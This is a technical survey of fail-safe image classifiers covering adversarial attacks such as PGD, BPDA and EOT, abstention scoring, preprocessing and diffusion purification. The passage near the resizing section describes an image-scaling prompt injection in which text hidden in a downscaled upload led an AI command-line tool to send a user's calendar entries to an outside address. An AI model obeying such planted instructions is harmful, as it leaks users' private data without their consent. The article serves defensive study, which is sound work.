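# Fail-safe image classifiers: preprocessing, ensemble agreement and confidence-based abstention under attack

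## What it means for an image classifier to fail safely

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as truck, frog or stop sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixel values into a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. They are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can usually cause a wrong answer by altering the picture, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

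An image classifier can be designed to (a) give the right answer even under attack or (b) give no answer when its label is unreliable. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue for the second approach with examples from medicine and driving. A diagnostic model that may be under attack can ask for further tests. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object can steer around it, come to a controlled stop or hand over to a person. These actions don't require the right label, only a sign that the classifier's label is unreliable. Withholding the label is called abstaining on the input, or rejecting it, and the action taken instead is the fallback. The safety of abstaining depends on the fallback and where it happens, since a controlled stop is more dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway than on an empty road.

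### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to a natural image but that the classifier labels differently. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, such as "frog" for a picture of a truck, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Researchers mostly measure closeness with one of three norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may make any change whose size is within a perturbation budget, written ε.

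Many of the published numbers come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. The usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each of a picture's 3,072 colour values, on a scale of 0 to 255, up or down by as much as 8. Moving all of them by the full 8 produces a change of L2 length about 1.74 (with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1). This is over three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so a result under one norm does not carry over to another. The budget also has to be small enough that the altered picture can still be classified. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

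The choice of 8/255 as the attack budget ε is arbitrary, and results depend heavily on it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained to withstand attack correctly classified 46.95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. For this reason, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε. When they changed ε from its customary L2 value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

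Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, they can only submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without the weights can still try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, creating adversarial images that fool it, and submitting those images to the real model. This often works because adversarial examples made on one network tend to fool others, even those trained differently on different data.

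An attacker may know a network's weights without knowing that it has a defence. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector by Grosse and colleagues, who had added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that reads handwritten digits. The detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change it needed grew by only about 10%, from an L2 length of 2.05 to 2.26. The 98.5% figure is accurate, but it is almost useless to anyone who expects attackers to have read about the detector. An attack like the second one, designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole system, is called an adaptive attack.

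### How an attack finds its perturbation

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to bring down its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. For an L∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus random noise that stays within the budget.
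2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, its sign tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds, and submit the result.

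In symbols, with x the original picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and Π the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a random start might move a colour value from 100 to 103. If the gradient stays positive, the next three steps raise it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

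Measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks, which classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, in several ways at the same budget. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look about ten percentage points better than it is, and every such figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Transfer attacks, which use images crafted against another network, did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% when seven-step PGD was run on an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when it was run on a copy with no special training.

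Twenty steps of PGD may be enough. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but they did not prove it and acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist.

Adversarial training, the defence they built on PGD, means attacking the network while training it. The trainer looks for weights θ that minimise the expected value of $\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network is then trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls it the only empirical defence that has held up over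 time. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255 was 73.71% in April 2026, for a model with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. An undefended network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The leading model dates from 2024 and needed 300 million extra synthetic training images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

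RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, two of them refinements of PGD. Because the sequence is fixed, it can miss a weakness specific to one design. For example, MeanSparse, an add-on fitted to the leading model, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to the add-on lowered that to 73.10%, and RobustBench lists it second. Robust models are also substantially less accurate on clean images than undefended models of the same architecture, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the robust models trailed the best undefended model by 29.47 points on average.

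Even the leading model mislabels more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under a change of 8 levels per colour value. A classifier that can decline to answer might turn some of those errors into abstentions.

### From image to fallback

A fail-safe classifier wraps further steps around the network:

image → preprocessing → one or more models → score → accept or abstain → fallback

The preprocessing filters, compresses or rebuilds the image to try to remove the manipulation. The models classify the result, and the system computes a score from their outputs, which might be one model's confidence or the degree to which several models agree. If the score clears a threshold, the system returns the label. Otherwise it abstains and the fallback takes over, which may be a human check, a second sensor, a safe stop or a refused request. Real designs leave out some of these steps, such as preprocessing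 when the system uses only a confidence threshold. A system that only filters its input always answers, because it has no threshold, so it cannot fail safely in this sense.

With these extra steps, an attacker needs a picture that both gets the wrong label and scores above the threshold. Plain PGD optimizes only for the wrong label. An adaptive attack includes both conditions in its loss and optimizes through the preprocessing and all the models at once.

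### When to abstain

The question of when a classifier should decline is much older than the attacks. C. K. Chow answered it in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, by attaching costs to the outcomes. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely label for the image x. Answering then costs 1 − p(x) on average and abstaining costs c, so the system should answer when

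$$p(x) \ge 1 - c$$

and abstain otherwise. If a human check costs a tenth as much as a mistake, c is 0.1 and the system answers only when it is at least 90% sure. Given correct probabilities, no other rule has a lower average cost.

The relative costs and the true probabilities are both hard to obtain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty of setting costs by asking the reader to imagine weighing a mistake against a disengagement for an autopilot. A neural network outputs scores that add up to 1, but these are not true probabilities, and an attacker can raise them like any other output. The attack that Carlini and Wagner use has a setting for how strongly the network should favour the wrong label.

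Selective classification drops the costs and works with error rates. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f proposes a label, and the selection function g is 1 if the system returns that label and 0 if it abstains. Usually g compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold θ, so that g(x) = 1 when κ(x) ≥ θ. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer:

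$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the answers, where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

The false rejection rate is the share of unaltered inputs on which the system abstains, which makes it one minus the coverage on clean images:

$$\mathrm{FRR} = \Pr_{x\ \mathrm{clean}}[g(x)=0] = 1-\phi_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

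Raising θ normally lowers both risk and coverage. A designer can set a maximum tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum tolerable coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions.

Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first of these routes, choosing θ on a set of labelled images so that the selective risk stays below a target with 99.9% probability. On CIFAR-10, with a network that was 93.54% accurate without abstention, a target of 1% gave a measured error rate of 0.92% at 78.56% coverage. The false rejection rate was therefore 21.44%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 6.5% of all images to about 0.7%, and that the network would have classified roughly three in four of the rejected images correctly.

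That guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, but an attacker's images do not. The 0.92% that the threshold gives on ordinary photographs is therefore not guaranteed for adversarial examples. Detectors built for attacks can also flag far more clean images. When Carlini and Wagner tried the extra-class detector on CIFAR-10, for which its designers had made no claim, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images, even though the attacker was unaware of the detector.

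### Keeping score under attack

Plain robust accuracy counts every abstention as a failure, so it cannot credit a system for failing safely. Tramèr needed a measure that could, in order to prove that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Write f(x) now for the output of the whole system, with ⊥ for an abstention, and d for the distance between two images. His robust risk with detection is

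$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right]$$

The system fails on an image if it misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if any perturbation within the budget makes it give a wrong label. Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as a failure. Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of test images on which the system does not fail.

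Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images that the system classifies correctly when clean. Under attack, the system classifies 300 correctly, rejects 500 and misclassifies 200. The attack fails on the 800 images that are rejected or classified correctly, so robust accuracy with rejection on this attack is 80%. But the system answers only 500 images and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 40%. When the system classifies all the clean images correctly, the error rate among its answers under attack equals the share of successful attacks divided by the coverage under attack, here 0.2 / 0.5.

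Either figure alone can mislead badly. Here is the same system beside three invented ones, each facing the same 1,000 images:

| System | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Robust accuracy with rejection | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 | 500 | 200 | 80% | 40% |
| Never rejects | 800 | 0 | 200 | 80% | 20% |
| Answers only when fooled | 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 100% |
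| Answers very rarely | 6 | 990 | 4 | 99.6% | 40% |

Robust accuracy with rejection measures how likely an attack is to succeed, while the error rate measures how far to trust the answers a system gives. Attacks succeed equally often against the first three systems, but someone who has to act on the answers would find the second tolerable and the third useless. The last system has the same error rate as the first but lets through one-fiftieth as many attacks.

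The 80% also holds only for the attack used. Tramèr's definition requires the system to withstand every perturbation within the budget, and a better attack might have found nearby versions of some of the 500 rejected images that pass the threshold. The figure also depends on which images are counted. If the 1,000 came from a test set of 1,250, and the system misclassified or rejected the other 250 without any attack, the figure for the whole set is 800 out of 1,250, or 64%.

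The condition on clean images prevents a system from looking safe by rejecting everything. Such a system never gives a wrong answer, even under attack. Laidlaw and Feizi measure natural and adversarial error separately and count an abstention on a clean image as an error, so this system has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%. They then add the two, multiplying the adversarial error by a weight λ, and a large λ can favor rejecting everything. The leading RobustBench model has a natural error of 6.32% and an adversarial error of at least 26.29%, so for any λ above about 3.6 the system that rejects everything gets the better total. Under Tramèr's definition, that system scores 0% whatever the weights, because it classifies no clean image correctly. The definition also limits systems that reject only some clean images. Robust accuracy with rejection can never exceed clean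 coverage, so a system that rejects 21% of ordinary photographs cannot score above 79%.

By contrast, this measure does not penalise rejections of attacked images. All 500 in the example count in the system's favour, even if the attacker was trying to make it abstain.

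## Filtering, compressing and randomising the image before classification

Preprocessing, the first step of the pipeline, is easy to add because a filter can sit in front of an existing classifier without any retraining. An attack usually changes each colour value by a few levels, in a pattern suited to one network. An operation that discards fine detail may also discard that pattern while leaving the object recognisable. In a fail-safe design, the filter is meant to reduce the number of working manipulations that later steps have to catch.

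### What each transformation discards

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The simplest is bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels (8 in their tests, instead of the usual 256). This removes small differences in brightness, including many of the attacker's changes. JPEG compression describes the picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely, so it tends to lose faint pixel-level noise. Cropping and rescaling keeps the content but moves it, so the perturbation reaches the network in the wrong place and at the wrong scale. The system cuts 30 random squares, each 90 pixels wide, from a 224-pixel image, enlarges them and averages the predictions.

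Total-variance minimisation drops half the pixels at random and looks for the smoothest picture that agrees with the rest. With x as the input and M a mask that is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for dropped ones, it solves

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here TV(z) sums the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels, and λ sets how strongly to favour smoothness. Fine texture raises TV, so little of it survives, whether or not an attacker added it. Image quilting replaces every original pixel, using 5 by 5 pixel patches from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs. Some versions choose at random among the ten closest matches for each position.

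These transformations can defeat an attacker who does not know about them, because PGD keeps whatever changes raise the loss of the undefended network, whether or not those changes would survive rounding or quilting. Guo and colleagues mostly tested attackers who had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation. The network classified 76% of clean images correctly, and without a defence the attacks nearly always succeeded. Averaging over crops raised accuracy under attack to between 40% and 60%, and total-variance minimisation and quilting raised it to between 30% and 40%.

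Retraining the network on transformed images helped much more. Quilting then blocked 80–90% of attacks, although the attacker had crafted the adversarial images on the original network. Once the attacker had the retrained network's weights (but still not the transformation), the network classified at most about half the images correctly even with the best defences, and Guo and colleagues called bit-depth reduction and JPEG weak. The filters also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 69.66% with quilting, 66.29% with total-variance minimisation and 65.41% with cropping.

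Random resizing and padding discards almost none of the image. Cihang Xie and colleagues, in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), enlarge a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and then place it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. This disrupts the alignment between the attacker's perturbation and the network's grid of filters. Adversarial examples from iterative attacks transferred poorly even between four versions that differed by one pixel of padding. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method took second place among the defences in a 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

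Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak transformations. Their system, BaRT, applies a random set of operations to each image, in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among the operations. Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. They explained that changes that fool the network after one combination of operations will often fail after another, and the attacker cannot know which combination will be used.

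### When the gradient disappears

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and impossible to differentiate. They expected median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. The problem with relying on such transformations is that they can make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it helps only until the attacker finds another way to search for those examples.

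Rounding to 8 levels shows how this happens, because it erases the perturbation on some pixels and magnifies it on others. The levels lie about 36.4 apart, at 0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on, and every colour value from 92 to 127 becomes 109. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can move a value of 100 anywhere from 92 to 108 without changing the network's input. But raising a value of 124 to 128 changes the rounded value from 109 to 146, so a change of 4 in the picture becomes a change of about 36 in the network's input. Of the 256 possible values, 112 lie close enough to a rounding boundary for this attacker to push them across it.

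Plain PGD cannot exploit this. The output of rounding is flat between boundaries, so its derivative there is zero, and the gradient gives no direction in which to move 124. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets round the obstacle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced it as a general attack on steps with missing or misleading gradients. The attacker runs the real preprocessor when computing the network's output, but uses a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. Many preprocessors return a picture close to the original, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. With F for the network's loss, g for the preprocessor and x̂ for the current picture, the approximation is

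$$\nabla_x F(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x F(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 for each level by which the rounded value increases. The true gradient with respect to the original pixel is 0.02 × 0 = 0, while BPDA gives 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. PGD with a step of 2 then moves the value from 124 to 126 and on to 128, where the rounded value jumps. A value of 100 climbs to 108 without changing the rounded value, which leaves the attacker no worse off. If the identity is too crude an approximation of g, the attacker can train a small network g̃ to imitate g and use its derivatives. The forward pass must still use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, their attacks became much weaker or failed completely.

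Randomness needs a different answer. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over the draws. If t is a transformation drawn from the defence's distribution T, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,F(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x F(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x F(t_i(x))$$

Suppose four draws give gradients of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 for one colour value. Their mean is 0.125, so EOT raises the value, whereas an attacker using only one of these draws would lower it half the time. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging ten draws at each step was enough to attack one randomised network successfully. If a defence is both random and non-differentiable, as quilting can be, the attacker combines the two techniques.

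### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attack, but without mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set. The two defences that held up both used forms of adversarial training.

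| Defence | Images | Accuracy the designers measured under attack | Accuracy under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The 0% accuracy for Guo and colleagues' transformations is at the smallest perturbation they had considered. Xie and colleagues had tried an attack on a few fixed resizing patterns and dismissed a search over many more as computationally impossible. EOT carried out that search by sampling. The network misclassified the resulting images in all ten runs, so the randomness did not help even occasionally.

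Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. It had seemed far more robust because the network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack. There was a sign of this in the designers' own results. Adversarial examples transferred from a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had cut it only to 80%, although an attacker with more information should never do worse.

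Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients. A single large step may beat many small ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient descent misses. Accuracy may also stay high as the allowed perturbation grows. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%, and if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. These signs are useful because they can be checked without knowing how the defence works, though a defence can mask its gradients without showing them.

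### A better attack on stacks of random transforms

Raff and colleagues knew about these results and tested BaRT with BPDA and EOT together. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) that this test was still too weak. They rebuilt BaRT, since its designers could not release the code, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell from 88.1% on clean images to 52.3% when the attack used trained stand-ins for most of the transformations, as in the original evaluation. It fell to 36.5% with the identity function as the stand-in for every transformation, and to 25.2% with exact gradients wherever they exist and stand-ins only for the rest.

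So using a trained stand-in can be worse than using none. The imitating networks were small, and each pixel of their output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. BaRT applies several operations in a row, so one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

To rule out the possibility that BaRT had simply used poor transformations, Sitawarin and colleagues built the best random-transformation defence they could. It used 33 differentiable transformations, and an automatic search chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The defence looked excellent under standard EOT, with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, but their improved attack cut that to 6.3%.

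The difference came from noise in the gradient. EOT averages the losses of separate draws, and those losses vary a lot. The improved attack averages the network's raw scores over the draws, then increases the highest-scoring wrong class's lead over the right one. It also gives more weight to the gradient along the network's shortcut connections and uses momentum from earlier steps to partly cancel the noise. Each of these changes mattered. The attack left 51% without momentum and 23% with momentum alone.

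AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, was less effective than plain EOT here and left accuracy at 85.5%. It normally stops attacking an image after the network's first mistake, which makes sense for a fixed network but not for a random one, where a single mistake may be due to chance. Judging this defence by AutoAttack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by 79 percentage points.

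The random transforms gave some protection on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 they kept 29.9% accuracy under the improved attack, and 41.3% when Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the network on attacked images. Two versions of adversarial training without randomness did better, at 45.3% and 46.9%. On Imagenette, combining random transforms with adversarial training reached only 8.7%, against 37.1% and 33.2% for the same two versions. The combination probably did worse because the improved attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength on a random defence, and limited computation allowed only 50 during training.

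### Compression that fills in plausible detail

The newest version of the idea replaces JPEG with a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild images. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several of these networks on ImageNet, all in front of ordinary classifiers. Designers train such a network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda D - \beta R$$

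The first term is the size of the compressed file. The distortion D measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original, and the realism R measures how closely rebuilt pictures as a group resemble natural photographs. Reducing distortion conflicts with improving realism when compression has removed detail, such as the texture of a tree's leaves. A blur then gives low distortion, but invented leaves look more real.

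JPEG itself did badly in these tests. In front of a standard network at 8/255, it kept 60.8% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it, 5.2% against one who differentiated through a smooth version of it, and 0.2% against BPDA with a trained stand-in. Repeating the compression 50 times, which some earlier work had suggested would help, gave 67.9% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker used only one.

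Hyperprior, an older learned compressor, was a clear case of gradient masking. Accuracy was 78.7% both on clean images and under white-box PGD at 8/255. Replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers barely changed the attack's effect, which means the gradients had carried no information. Attacking through a trained stand-in reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

The realistic compressors held up better. One of them, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so Räber and colleagues could vary this while keeping the design the same. Most of their comparisons use ten steps of PGD, but they also ran longer attacks on 5,000 images. Clean accuracy was 46.1% at low realism and 62.0% at high realism, and under attack the figures were:

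| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Räber and colleagues offer two reasons why realism helps. A realistic picture has none of the blur and blockiness that confuse a classifier trained on photographs, and the invented detail hides what remains of the perturbation. The attacker also has fewer perturbations to choose from. Successful ones followed the edges of objects, because the compressor removed unstructured noise.

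Räber and colleagues conclude that CRDR withstands attacks because it is robust, not because the attacks' optimisation fails. Attackers usually did best with the true gradients, whereas a substitute should work better if those gradients were masked. The loss was also no more uneven at high realism than at low realism. But in both cases it was about six times as uneven as for the bare classifier, and Räber and colleagues accept that CRDR masks its gradients to some degree.

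In the table, accuracy at 8/255 fell by nearly three-quarters between 10 and 400 attack steps, so most of the apparent protection came from stopping the attack early. At 4/255, accuracy had almost levelled off at 19.2%, and the gap between low and high realism remains after allowing for the difference in clean accuracy. CRDR probably does give some real protection at 4/255, unless a better attack reduces it, as the improved attack did for random transforms. This protection is small compared with that of eleven robust classifiers from RobustBench, which kept between 58.0% and 70.7% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 without compression. Putting CRDR in front of them lowered the accuracy of every one.

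Other preprocessing defences have caused larger losses. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three learned denoisers in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network alone kept 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but with a denoiser and an attacker who knew of it, accuracy fell to between 16% and 19%. In one comparison, the attacker made the denoiser amplify the perturbation, so that the "cleaned" images were more than twice as far from the originals as the attacked images had been. Zhou and colleagues then trained a denoiser on attacks against the whole system, which brought accuracy back to 43.3%, roughly the same as with no denoiser.

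### The resizing step as a target

Most classifiers already preprocess images for a purpose other than defence. The network accepts images of one fixed size, so software shrinks larger ones to fit. Xiao, Chen and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) that an attacker can make a large image that becomes a completely different picture when shrunk.

An image-scaling attack is easiest to explain with nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies some pixels and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 2,240 to 224 pixels per side keeps one pixel in ten in each direction, or one in a hundred overall. The attacker works out which pixels the software will copy and writes the target picture into them. A person looking at the full-size image sees the other 99%, perhaps with faint speckling. Smoother methods such as bilinear and bicubic scaling blend several pixels, but many implementations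 still ignore most of the image when the reduction is large.

The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, and does not need gradients or access to the classifier. The attack also falls outside the budgets that the defences above assume, because it changes few pixels but may change each of them completely. A network that withstands every perturbation of 8/255 does not stop it, because the scaled image that the network receives is an ordinary picture of something else. For the same reason, a confidence threshold may not reject the image.

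In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used the method against AI products that accept images, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. These products run on language models that follow written instructions, so the hidden picture contained text. The user uploaded what looked like an ordinary image, and when the software shrank it, instructions appeared in the smaller version, which the user never saw. In the demonstration, the model then sent the user's calendar entries to an outside address through a connected service that could act without asking permission.

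Defending against this attack is easier than defending against small perturbations. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each region, so an attacker can't control the result by changing only a few of them. Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk, or otherwise showing the user the image that the model will receive. A size limit is also a form of abstention, and it doesn't depend on a score that an attacker could push above a threshold.

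## Purifying the image with a generative model

Purification goes further than the learned compressors by using a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to rebuild the whole picture before an ordinary classifier receives it. The model's training images contain no attack patterns, so the rebuilt picture should keep the object and lose the perturbation.

Defense-GAN, from 2018, used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The defence searches for the numbers that produce the image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Later purifiers used energy-based models, which give realistic images low scores, and changed the input in many small, noisy steps to lower its score. Diffusion models became the main approach in 2022 with DiffPure.

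Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, list the accuracy of several purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under BPDA combined with EOT. PixelDefend, a 2018 system that redraws the image pixel by pixel, kept 9% accuracy. Two energy-based purifiers from 2021 kept 54.9% and 66.9%, and DiffPure kept 81.5%. These figures are weak evidence of steady progress, because BPDA turned out to be a poor test of diffusion purifiers.

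### How DiffPure works

To train a diffusion model, its designers add noise to photographs and teach a network to predict that noise. Nie and colleagues turned such a model into a defence:

1. Fix a time t*, which sets how much noise to add. At time 0 the picture has no added noise, and at the end of the model's schedule it is nothing but noise.
2. Add random noise to the submitted picture up to time t*.
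3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the system removes part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

With x₀ as the submitted picture and ε as random noise from a normal distribution, one forward step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

where α_t is slightly below 1. All the steps up to time t combine into one:

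$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$$

Suppose ᾱ is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1. The picture then keeps about 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attacker's 8 levels are small beside that. Each reverse step uses the network's noise estimate ε_θ:

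$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here z_t is the fresh noise and σ_t is its strength.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow closer as more noise is added to both. The theorem does not guarantee that the purified image still shows the same object. With too little noise, the perturbation remains, and with too much, denoising may produce a realistic image of something else.

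In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a test where an AI agent picks a product from a web page containing an altered photo. The attacker did not know about the purifier. The noise level is a fraction of the full schedule.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
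| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

### How 70.64% became 46.84%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure achieves 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to the 73.71% of the leading RobustBench model, without retraining the classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report that the figure fell to 46.84% and 45.83% in two later evaluations, and to 16.8% in a third that also removed the randomness.

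Computing the gradient was much of the difficulty, because a white-box attacker has to differentiate through every reverse step, and each step runs a large network. The usual method keeps every intermediate result in memory, which becomes impractical over a hundred steps or more. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the process. Its gradients are approximate, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lee and Kim that evaluating with the method can overstate robust accuracy.

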